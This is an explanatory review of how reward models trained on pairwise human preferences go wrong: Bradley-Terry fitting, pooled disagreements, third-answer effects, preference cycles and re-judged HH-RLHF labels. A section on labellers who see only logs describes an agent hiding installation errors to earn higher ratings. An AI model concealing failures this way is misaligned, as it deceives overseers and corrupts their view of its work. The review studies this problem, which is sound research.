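# Systematic errors in reward models trained on pairwise human preferences

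## How a reward model learns from pairwise choices, and what counts as an error

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. People compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from those picks to give any answer a numerical score, and developers then adjust the language model to write answers that score highly. The method suits tasks such as giving helpful advice or refusing a request tactfully, where nobody can write down a formula for success but most people can say which of two replies they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as machine learning.

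During fine-tuning, the reward model replaces the human judge, so its errors affect what the language model learns. If the reward model scores long answers slightly higher regardless of their content, the language model learns to write long answers. This scoring bias is a systematic error, meaning a deviation from some standard of quality that recurs with an identifiable feature of the prompt or the answer.

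### From a choice to a score

One example is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to a set of prompts. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. Then, for about 33,000 prompts, it had labellers rank between four and nine answers that its models had written. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Many other projects show the labeller just two answers. Both methods produce preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt and a label for which one the labeller chose.

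The team built the reward model from a copy of the language model they had trained on the contractors' answers. They removed the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into words, and had the network output a single number instead. They used a version with 6 billion parameters, partly because training at 175 billion could be unstable.

Labellers never supply such numbers themselves. What connects the numbers to the choices is an assumption that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952, by which the probability of choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of answers A and B to the same prompt, then

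P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)])).

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. The probability is one half when the two rewards are equal and approaches 1 as A's reward rises further above the other answer's. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by adjusting the reward model to lower a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the answer the labeller chose.

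Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the formula gives A a 0.69 chance of winning. If the labeller chose A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37, and training widens the gap slightly. If the labeller chose B, the probability of the recorded choice is only 0.31, the loss is 1.17, and training pushes the two scores towards each other more than twice as strongly. The calculation doesn't include the labeller's reasons or, usually, the strength of the preference. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes early work at Anthropic in which labellers marked their preference on an eight-point scale, which the developers reduced to chosen and rejected for training.

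The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would fit the same choice equally well. A score therefore has no meaning on its own. Ouyang and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting all scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

### What the score does to the language model

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection, which leaves the language model unchanged. A developer samples N answers to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies this method to software agents that must repair damage they have caused. The language model proposes several recovery plans, and a reward model trained on human choices between plans picks among them. Only the order of the scores matters in best-of-N selection, so an unearned bonus does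 harm when it is large enough to give the wrong candidate the highest score.

Fine-tuning goes further and changes the language model, which in this role goes by the name of policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers restrain the process with a penalty for drifting away from the reference policy, which is the language model as it stood before this stage. The policy π should maximise

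expected reward − β × KL(π, reference policy).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy, averaged over the policy's own answers. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the policy from collapsing into a few high-scoring answers.

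This objective has an exact solution. For a prompt x and an answer y, the best policy is

π(y given x) = reference probability of y × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Take the two answers from before, with rewards 1.2 and 0.4, and let the reference policy produce them equally often. With β = 1 the fine-tuned policy favours A by 2.2 to 1, exactly the odds at which labellers would choose it. With β = 0.2 the odds are 55 to 1. Labellers who would pick A 69 per cent of the time have then produced a policy that, between these two answers, gives A 98 per cent of the time. If 0.2 of A's reward was an undeserved bonus for length, that bonus alone multiplied the odds by 2.7. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the formula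 explains why an error too small to change many pairwise verdicts can still change how a policy writes.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the same labels with the same loss, without a separate reward model. DPO treats an answer's implicit reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for that answer to the reference policy's. This follows from the solution above because the unknown Z(x) cancels in comparisons between two answers to the same prompt.

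### Where developers still use learned rewards

For some tasks, a program can replace the reward model. If a sum has a known answer or code must pass a test, developers can use the result of the check as a "verifiable" reward. The team behind the language model Mellum 2 used only verifiable rewards in its reinforcement-learning stage, with a check for every prompt. It preferred to avoid a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal" (*Mellum2 Technical Report*, 2026). The guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) also recommends verifiable rewards wherever a task allows them, but says learned rewards still have a place in open-ended helpfulness, which mostly can't be checked this way.

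Some training runs use both programmatic checks and reward models. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) mixed chat prompts with prompts from mathematics or web tasks and tried three arrangements: a program for the checkable prompts and a reward model for the chat prompts; the two kinds of reward in sequence; and one preference-trained reward model for everything. The last kept the gains in mathematics and added most of the gains in open-ended tasks, so the domains of the two kinds of reward are less separate than one might expect. For story writing, which has no answer key, *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) describes a reward model trained partly on human preference labels.

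That model is a generative reward model, a newer type that writes a critique and then gives a verdict, instead of simply outputting a scalar score. According to Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, developers now mostly train such models by reinforcement learning, rewarding verdicts that match the pairwise preference label. A correct verdict can therefore earn full reward even if the critique is poor, and Wang and colleagues consider these spurious successes a considerable source of noise.

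The labeller is often no longer a person. Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF use another AI model's judgements, or a ready-made reward model, to avoid the cost of collecting human choices. Outsiders don't know how the leading developers divide the work between people and AI. As of 2026, Lambert knew of no open model whose makers had released all its human preference data together with the methods used to collect it, which limits how far outsiders can trace an error to its source.

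### Four yardsticks

Researchers have used different standards to decide when a reward score is wrong. The most common is the recorded label, which gives pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen answer higher. When Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups and trained on four at a time, the reward models reached 72.4 per cent accuracy on the labellers who had supplied training data and 69.6 per cent on the group left out. Both figures are close to the rate at which the labellers agreed with one another, about 73 per cent. Pairwise accuracy is easy to compute, but it counts a reward model as wrong whenever the labeller made a mistake and the model did not.

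A more demanding standard is what the labeller would choose on reflection, with more time or better information. That choice isn't recorded, so researchers use substitutes. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, a public collection of human choices between assistant replies. Each model saw the same pairs in a different order. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the ten models on average scored the rejected reply higher, even though all ten had been trained to prefer the other one. The researchers then had GPT-4 judge pairs from the validation set. It agreed with the recorded label in 16 per cent of the 500 pairs where the models' scores supported that label least, and in 96 per cent of the 500 where they supported it most. The reward models are wrong about the first group if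 judged by the recorded labels, but most of those labels are themselves wrong if judged by GPT-4.

Many of the labellers probably made mistakes that they would admit. But GPT-4 is not the labeller, and a language model acting as judge may share preferences with reward models that are also language models. Labellers may not settle on a single answer even after reflection. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, object that reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward, whereas people's preferences change over time.

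Using factual correctness as the standard avoids these difficulties when a question has a true answer, but it does not help in choosing between two poems. Pairwise comparisons also do not measure correctness. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer need only be better than the alternative shown. Both answers can therefore be false. A reward model that ranks the less mistaken answer higher has learned correctly from that pair, which could not have taught it that either answer was false.

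The last standard is what the designers intended, and their own instructions to labellers can depart from it. During training, Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first, even when the user asked for something potentially harmful. In the final evaluation, they told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". A reward model that scores helping with a dangerous request above refusing it may match its training labels perfectly and still be wrong by this standard. Outsiders can rarely apply this standard to commercial systems. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that OpenAI has published a statement of how its models should behave, but that the link from training data to behaviour remains largely unaudited.

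Whether a reward model has made an error can depend on the standard used, as one of InstructGPT's answers shows. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict it accurately, and listed the size and density of the ball among the many uncertain factors. Ouyang and colleagues note that the pumpkin would probably burst. They suspect the hedging arose partly because they told labellers to reward humility about what one knows, so labellers may have rewarded hedging and the reward model learned to do the same. If a labeller compared this reply with "It would almost certainly burst" and, with the instructions in mind, chose the hedge, a reward model that scored the hedge higher would make no error by the recorded label. It would still err by factual correctness, since the direct answer is the better prediction,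 and by the intentions of the designers, who list such hedging among the model's mistakes. We don't know whether it would also err by the labeller's judgment on reflection.

### Random and systematic errors, and where they arise

Some labelling errors are random, as when a tired labeller clicks the wrong button. Suppose one label in ten is reversed this way. An answer that would have won 69 per cent of comparisons now wins 65 per cent, and the reward gap that best fits the data falls from 0.8 to about 0.63. The reward model's predictions become less confident, but with enough data it still ranks the answers correctly. Now suppose that labellers in a hurry pick whichever answer looks more thorough because it is longer. These mistakes all favour the same kind of answer, so more labels from the same people only reinforce the reward model's bias towards length.

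Systematic errors can enter at several points, and sorting them by origin helps because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Some begin in the label, as the hedging probably did. Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user even when that makes the answer less accurate or the advice worse, can begin there too. Lambert attributes it to human weaknesses that labelling instructions seldom cover. More careful instructions might reduce these errors, while a larger reward model would only reproduce them more closely.

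Other errors come from the comparison format and would occur even if labellers were perfectly careful. In one HH-RLHF example, the user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. The chosen reply asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the rejected one asks what kind of program the user is looking for. Wang and colleagues' ten reward models gave the two nearly identical scores. Because labellers must pick a winner, the dataset still records a preference, which has the same weight in the loss as a choice between refusing to reveal a singer's home address and revealing it.

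The fitted model adds errors of its own. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on identical labels, yet the models' scores differed widely on some pairs. Since the labels were the same, the differences must come from the order of training and whatever solution each network happened to reach. The Bradley-Terry formula is also a source of model error because it places every choice on a single scale, whether or not people's preferences fit on one.

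The training data may also contain accidental regularities. For example, the better answers in a dataset may happen to be longer because knowledgeable replies take more words. A reward model can then score well by counting words, even though every label is correct, but this shortcut fails when someone pads a poor answer. Length is then a spurious feature, meaning that it changes the reward without making the answer better. When Wang and colleagues trained only on the tenth of the data with the strongest preferences, the training loss fell rapidly to zero, which they took as a sign that the reward model was learning surface patterns.

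Finally, later optimisation can create errors that no test on the original pairs would have found. In the InstructGPT project, most comparisons were between answers from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, and a policy in training soon produces answers unlike those. Where the reward model scores these new answers too highly, training pushes the policy to produce more of them. The result can be overoptimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while quality by an independent measure falls. Ouyang and colleagues added their penalty for drifting from the reference policy to limit this, but the penalty does not change the reward model's scores.

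## Theory: what binary comparisons cannot determine

Some errors in a reward model would shrink if developers collected more labels or more careful ones, but others would remain even with unlimited, honest labels. To isolate the second kind, theorists assume that the developer knows exactly what share of people would choose each answer in every pair, then work out which reward functions are consistent with those shares.

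### What the choice frequencies fix

If the Bradley-Terry model holds, a developer can calculate the reward gap between two answers from the share of choices each receives. If 69 per cent of choices go to answer A, for example, inverting the logistic function gives a gap of 0.8. These gaps determine the rewards of all the answers to a prompt up to one arbitrary constant, which cancels in the formula for the fine-tuned policy. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that such comparisons completely determine the best policy. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows that the estimated reward also converges if the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. The error falls with the square root of the number of comparisons, but only for features on which the compared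 answers differ. If the data contain few examples of some answers, a policy that simply maximises the fitted reward can remain much worse than the best one at any sample size.

The constant does matter when someone compares scores across prompts. If labellers only compare poems with poems and recipes with recipes, a poem's score of 3 and a recipe's score of 2 do not show that the poem is better. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the general point that two items' scores are comparable only if similar comparisons connect the items.

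Labels do not record how strong a preference is, so the size of a reward gap depends only on how often people disagree and the assumed reason for their disagreement. If everybody prefers A to B, the best-fitting gap is infinite, whether A corrects a fatal dosage error or a misplaced comma. If 69 per cent prefer A, the gap is 0.8 only if we assume that the disagreement comes from logistic noise of a fixed size. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) relaxes this assumption by giving each answer a mean reward and a spread. Doubling all the means and spreads then leaves every choice probability unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine the scale of the rewards.

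*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes a more damaging ambiguity, between the quality of the answers and the labeller's habits. In its model, the log-odds of choosing A over B equal the reward gap multiplied by the labeller's attention, plus a default, which is the labeller's tendency to favour one answer regardless of quality. With full attention, log-odds of 0.8 could mean that A is better by 0.8 and there is no default, or that B is better by 0.5 and a default of 1.3 favours A, perhaps because A is longer. For any rewards, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices, so neither a larger reward model nor more labels of the same kind can separate the rewards from the defaults. The proof lets the default differ freely from pair to pair, so a developer with independent evidence about labellers' habits might avoid the problem by restricting the defaults.

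A reward model can fit its comparison data perfectly and still not measure quality. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the exact condition under which Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce a dataset. Each item must have a single number such that, for every pair A and B in the data, the frequency with which A beats B divided by the frequency with which B beats A equals A's number divided by B's.

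The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each answer has a score and that the difference between two scores sets the log-odds of one answer beating the other. A developer can guarantee that the data meet this condition by drawing winners from a "good" source and losers, independently, from a "bad" one. An answer's reward is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the good source to its probability under the bad one. Suppose the good source opens 60 per cent of its answers with a greeting and the bad source 20 per cent, and the sources otherwise write alike. Adding a greeting then raises the reward by ln 6, or about 1.8. When the data violate the condition, training finds the scores whose predicted probabilities come closest to the real ones, giving most weight to the pairs compared most often, so the fitted reward depends partly on which comparisons the developer collected.

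### Pooling people who want different things

The Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement as noise around one shared set of rewards. Suppose instead that 60 per cent of people value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 40 per cent value A at 0 and B at 10. Everyone chooses without error. A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons, so the fitted reward is higher for A by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, although the mean value is 0.6 for A and 4 for B. If the reference policy generates A and B equally often, fine-tuning with β = 0.2 produces a policy that generates A 7.6 times as often as B.

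If the minority valued B at only 1 instead of 10, every label would be the same, but A would have the higher mean, by 0.6 to 0.4. No algorithm can therefore rank the two answers correctly in both cases from the labels alone.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a general version of this. It uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the labeller is or which instructions they followed. With hidden context, every deterministic algorithm that turns comparisons into scores has some population for which its scores fail to follow average utility, even with unlimited comparisons.

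They also found that Bradley-Terry training instead ranks answers by their Borda counts. An answer's Borda count, named after a voting rule, is the average probability that it beats the other available answers. An equivalent formula replaces each person's utility for an answer with the answer's percentile in that person's own ranking of all the answers, then averages over people. This discards how strongly people prefer an answer, since someone who desperately needs it and someone who slightly prefers it to the rest both put it at the top of the scale.

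Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which slightly benefits the majority but greatly harms the students who need it.

They also tested the theorem on synthetic data, with alternatives placed on a scale from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, everyone's utility equals the position on the scale. From 0.8 upwards, utility is twice the position for half the choosers and zero for the other half, so the mean still equals the position. The alternative at 1 has the highest mean, but its Borda count is 0.55, compared with about 0.9 for an alternative just below 0.8. The fitted reward closely followed the Borda count.

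The Borda theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of uniformly random pairs, and a reward model that can represent any set of scores. In practice, developers take pairs from their language models' outputs, and Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that a typical answer is compared with only one other answer, once. The Borda count is therefore an idealised description of what a working reward model learns. The impossibility result still applies to real datasets, because it holds even with unlimited labels on every pair, and real datasets contain less information than that.

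If hidden context adds independent noise with the same, reasonably behaved distribution to every answer's utility, the fitted reward still ranks answers by their average utility. But average utility is not obviously the right standard, because it can favor the people with the most extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to them could be dangerous.

Human error also weakens this result, because people make more mistakes when they care less. Suppose each person in the first example follows their own Bradley-Terry model. Those who value A at 1 and B at 0 now pick B 27 per cent of the time, while those who value B at 10 almost never pick A. B therefore wins 56 per cent of comparisons. The fitted reward correctly ranks B above A, but by only 0.25, while their mean values differ by 3.4.

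How much can go wrong in this kinder setting? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by dividing the best achievable average utility by the average utility of the policy a method produces, and taking the worst case over all populations. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a parameter s sets how reliably people choose what they prefer. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio below

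(s/2) × (1 + e^−s) / (1 − e^−s).

At s = 5, a person picks a perfect answer over a worthless one 99.3 per cent of the time. The bound is then about 2.5, so some population would get only 40 per cent of the average utility available to it. The worst case for RLHF with a limit on drift from the reference policy grows exponentially in s. These results are worst cases for a single prompt and don't indicate how ordinary users fare. They also assume logistic noise in each person's choices, which Lang and colleagues call false in practice but useful as an optimistic simplification.

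Real preference data contain hidden context. Half the comparisons in the HH-RLHF dataset record which reply was more helpful and honest, and half record which was less harmful, but a reward model trained on the whole set is not given the criterion each labeller used. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both, then used them to score pairs of replies to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful reply higher in 52.4 per cent of pairs, the one trained on harmlessness labels in 3.7 per cent, and the combined one in 25.1 per cent. The harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, so neither half could replace the full dataset.

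As a remedy, they propose a distributional reward, which gives each answer a range of possible utilities instead of one number. A wide range suggests that hidden context matters for that answer. In one version, differences between answers explained 89 per cent of the variance in utility on the helpfulness data and 77 per cent on the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent on the combined data, so the method detected the mixture without any information about the two questions. Scoring answers by the low end of their range cut the preference for harmful replies to 20.3 per cent in this version and 13.4 per cent in another. Without this pessimistic scoring, both versions favoured harmful replies more often than the ordinary combined model did.

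Distributional rewards still cannot recover average utility from comparisons alone, because the impossibility theorem also applies to them. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* therefore adds information about single answers. If utilities are normally distributed and the developer also knows how likely each answer's utility is to exceed each of two fixed thresholds, the developer can identify the mean and spread of each answer's utility.

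Pairwise choices are similarly limited when a model includes several types of labeller. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices cannot identify the types, and that labellers would have to rank three or more answers. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), however, reports that almost all mixtures of two Bradley–Terry populations can be distinguished if people compare every pair among at least five items, though some mixtures produce identical choices. Preference datasets rarely come close to comparing every pair.

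### How a third answer can reverse a verdict

The Bradley-Terry formula extends to queries with more than two answers. Each answer's chance of winning is the exponential of its reward, divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the answers offered. The extended formula assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), meaning that the odds between two answers stay the same when a third is added. Near-duplicates break this assumption. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong et al., 2024) gives the example of guessing someone's favourite pet. If people divide evenly between "dog" and "cat", adding "feline" should leave "dog" with half the choices, but the formula gives it a third because all three answers have equal rewards.

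This can reverse the order of the rewards. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer one kind of answer, 40 per cent prefer another, and nobody has a preference among answers of their favourite kind. Labellers choose between two answers of the popular kind and one of the other. The two popular answers split the 60 per cent and get 30 per cent each, while the third gets 40. Rewards that match these shares put the less popular kind ahead by ln(4/3) = 0.29. If labellers had seen one answer of each kind, the popular kind would have led by ln(3/2) = 0.41.

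In their general result, Xu and colleagues let a language model write the answers that labellers see. Popular answers earn the lower reward if, in queries that contain both kinds of answer, their share of the choices is smaller than their share of the answers. For example, suppose the model writes the popular kind 80 per cent of the time and each query has four answers. Popular answers then make up 66 per cent of the answers in mixed queries but win only 60 per cent of the choices there, so they earn the lower reward. As the data grow, fine-tuning eliminates the popular kind altogether. This cannot happen with two answers per query, because a mixed query then always contains one of each kind.

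Xu and colleagues reproduced the effect in a reward model built on the XXS version of Google's PaLM 2. They used one prompt, which asked whether Oppenheimer had won a Nobel Prize, and collected answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5's answers tended to be brief, and GPT-4's tended to be more informative. They also used GPT-4 to simulate the labeller, instructing it to prefer informative answers 70 per cent of the time and concise ones 30 per cent. They built two training sets of 800 queries each. Each query in the first set had one answer from each model, while each query in the second had one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. The simulated labeller picked a GPT-4 answer about 70 per cent of the time in both sets.

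When trained on pairs of answers, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70 per cent of 1,000 test pairs and almost always scored GPT-4's answer above GPT-3.5's. When trained on queries with four answers, three from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5, it picked the preferred answer in less than 50 per cent of test pairs and tended to score GPT-3.5's answer higher. The three GPT-4 answers had split 70 per cent of the choices in the training data, so each was chosen about 23 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for the GPT-3.5 answer.

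The experiment used one question and no human labellers, and it tested a query format that most projects avoid. Splitting full rankings into pairs, as InstructGPT did, avoids the problem, because a labeller who likes informative answers would rank all three GPT-4 answers above the GPT-3.5 one. Splitting a choice of one favourite into pairs would not help in this example, although Xu and colleagues suggest it might in general. If the favourite counts as the winner over each of the other answers, GPT-3.5 gets three wins over GPT-4 in 30 per cent of queries and GPT-4 gets one win over GPT-3.5 in the other 70 per cent, so GPT-3.5 still leads by an average of 0.9 wins per query to 0.7.

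Some training methods fail even when people compare only two answers at a time, because they use the policy's own log-probability of an answer as its reward. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer one idea to another, and the preferred idea has 10 equivalent wordings while the other has 100. To match these preferences, the policy must make each wording of the preferred idea 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the other, so the preferred idea gets a total probability of only 13 per cent. Long answers have more equivalent wordings than short ones, so Xu and colleagues expect these methods to favour long answers. DPO, which divides the policy's probability of an answer by the reference policy's, avoids this failure when queries contain two answers.

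### Majorities that run in a circle

Even when labellers see only pairs, an irrelevant alternative can change the result through the Borda count. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people choosing a colour. Two of them rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats either rival by three votes to two, but red has the higher Borda count because it wins seven comparisons in total and blue wins six. The researchers generated 2,048 comparisons from this population and used them to fine-tune Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. After standard RLHF, the model answered red almost every time. With green removed from the options, it answered blue.

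Sometimes no answer wins a majority against every other answer. Suppose Ana ranks red above blue above green, Bob ranks green above red above blue, and Carla ranks blue above green above red. Each ranking is consistent, yet two out of three people prefer red to blue, blue to green, and green to red. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three colours the same reward, and small chance differences in training then determine which colour the policy favours. In the simulation, the policy converged on green in every run.

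Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the reward with a maximal lottery, which is a probability distribution over answers that no other distribution beats on average in majority comparisons. This lottery is the equilibrium strategy in a game where two players each propose an answer and the winner's payoff is the majority margin. An answer that beats every rival gets all the probability, while the three colours in the circle get a third each. Nash learning from human feedback, an existing family of methods, trains language models towards this equilibrium. In the simulations, one such method produced blue in the first example, whether or not green was an option, and split its answers about equally in the second.

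The researchers built these disagreements into synthetic data, so the simulations don't show how often real labels form such cycles. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* lists cycles among the known violations of the Bradley-Terry model and attributes them to different features dominating different comparisons. A maximal lottery doesn't recover the intensity of preferences either. In the example where 40 per cent of people value B at 10, it would choose A with certainty. But it has the better guarantee when people's choices are noisy. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning's worst-case loss stays near s/2, which for large s is about the lowest that any method can guarantee from one comparison per person.

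### Keeping only the order

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need to meet many of these requirements. Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, so any increasing transformation of the true reward is good enough, even if the choice probabilities are wrong. They therefore treat the Bradley-Terry loss as one option among several. They propose training an ordinary classifier to predict, for each answer separately, whether it won or lost its comparison, and using the classifier's output as the score.

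They assume that one true utility exists, and that labellers pick the better answer at least half the time and more reliably as the gap widens. This is weaker than assuming logistic noise, but it still rules out the pooling example, because it implies that the 40 per cent who choose B are mistaken. Their theorem on recovering the true order also requires the model to agree with more than 85 per cent of the labels, and InstructGPT's reward models agreed with only about 72 per cent. Order alone is also not enough for fine-tuning with a drift penalty, because doubling every score preserves the order but has the same effect as halving β.

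### Labellers who see only part of the work

All these objectives assume that labellers know what they are choosing between. Lang and colleagues drop that assumption. In their main example, a software agent is used to install graphics drivers and a related package, CUDA, and the labeller sees only a log. The agent can keep error messages out of the log by adding a short command. When CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the labeller can't tell whether the agent skipped that step or tried it, failed and hid the error.

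Honest labels can then reward concealment. Suppose, for illustration, that the labeller values a skipped installation at 0, a visible failure at −4 and a hidden failure at −5. If she thinks a log without errors has a 10 per cent chance of hiding a failure, she values it at −0.5 and prefers it to one with an error. The reward model learns her valuation correctly, and the agent learns to hide its errors. The agent has an incentive to show errors only if she puts the chance of a hidden failure above 80 per cent.

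Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The labeller overestimates the learned policy more than the optimal one, which makes the learned policy look better. They also define overjustification, in which a policy gives up real performance to avoid being underestimated. For example, an agent might fill the log with detail the user doesn't want, because a suspicious labeller would otherwise assume it had done nothing. They prove that if training on such labels produces a suboptimal policy, and the optimal policy looks worse to the labeller, the learned policy must show at least one of these two faults.

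The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, logistic choices based on what the labeller believes happened, and a fixed rule connecting events to what she sees. It also assumes that she doesn't know the agent's policy. If she knew it exactly and reasoned perfectly, the problem would disappear, but Lang and colleagues consider that unrealistic. The basic condition, that people judge work they cannot fully see, is common in practice. Lang and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT users who rate answers without seeing the web pages the system has read.

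A developer who knew what labellers believed could try to correct for those beliefs, but some ambiguity may remain. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the labeller's choices show only the average value she places on the two cases. A reward function can therefore fit every label while assigning far too much reward to suppression, provided it assigns correspondingly less to the other case.

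Lang and colleagues tried such a correction in four small simulations with a labeller whose beliefs they knew exactly. Standard training failed in all four. The correction found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of these successes to luck because the labels still left the reward ambiguous. They also prove that small mistakes about the labeller's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward when no such ambiguity exists. A developer working with real labellers would have to estimate their beliefs, which can differ between people.

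## Studies of the labels and of what training takes from them

A theorem can establish what would happen if labellers shared a habit or judged work they couldn't fully see, but whether real labellers do so has to be checked in particular datasets. Researchers have tried to check this by having other people re-judge recorded choices and by looking for features that predict which answer wins. Some have also retrained reward models on altered data, since a model can learn a bad rule even from good labels.

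### How often labellers agree

Labellers in the InstructGPT project agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons, and the project's reward models matched their choices about as often. The reward models may still have had more to learn, because datasets with the same agreement rate can differ in the highest accuracy they allow. Suppose that in every pair, 84 per cent of labellers would pick the same answer. Two labellers then agree 73 per cent of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), and a reward model that always scored the more popular answer higher would match a single labeller's choice 84 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that labellers are unanimous on 46 per cent of pairs and evenly split on the rest. They still agree 73 per cent of the time, but even the best possible reward model would match only 73 per cent of their choices. A reward model with 72 per cent accuracy would therefore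 be 12 percentage points below the maximum on the first dataset and 1 point below it on the second.

Agreement also depends on what people have to judge. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in language-model outputs and collected repeated judgements on 200 pairs of outputs. They measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when everyone agrees. It was 0.94 for whether an output refused the request and 0.64 for whether it contained a factual error, which takes more work to check.

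But high agreement among labellers doesn't guarantee accuracy. If they all trust a confident tone, they will all accept a false statement that is confidently worded. Researchers need judgments from outside the group to detect a shared mistake.

### Re-judging Anthropic's helpful and harmless pairs

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, checked the human preference labels in the HH-RLHF dataset. They began with eight reward models that scored high on RewardBench, a public benchmark, and counted, for each pair of replies, how many of the models scored the chosen reply above the rejected one.

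| Reward models agreeing with the label | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

Most of the reward models in the committee disagreed with more than a quarter of the labels. This alone doesn't make those labels wrong, because reward models can share a bias. For example, eight models that all overvalue length could all disagree with a correct label that favours the shorter response.

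Yeh and colleagues therefore drew 40 pairs from each of the four groups, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, and gave all 160 to three annotators. For each pair, the annotators had to decide whether the chosen reply was better, the rejected one was better, both were good or both were bad, and explain why. As in Anthropic's original collection, they received no strict definition of "better". Their agreement ranged from fair (above 0.2) to moderate (above 0.4) on Fleiss's kappa, another chance-corrected measure.

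The annotators mostly agreed with the committee of reward models. The more reward models agreed with an original label, the more often the annotators did too. When no reward model agreed, the annotators usually preferred the reply originally labeled as rejected. In one such pair, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The chosen reply suggests talking with the dog and letting it say what it needs, while the rejected one recommends a large bed, a pillow and toys.

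Yeh and colleagues then used the annotators' explanations to sort the unreliable labels by cause. Among pairs where no reward model supported the label and most annotators rejected it, 64 per cent were plain mistakes by the original labeller, though this figure is based on at most 40 pairs. Where the three annotators disagreed, only 2 per cent of cases were plain mistakes. In 37 per cent, the annotators noticed the same flaw but differed over how serious it was. In 29 per cent, they looked for different things, such as a direct answer or a clarifying question. Another 28 per cent were matters of taste, such as whether a tourist should visit a zoo or go shopping.

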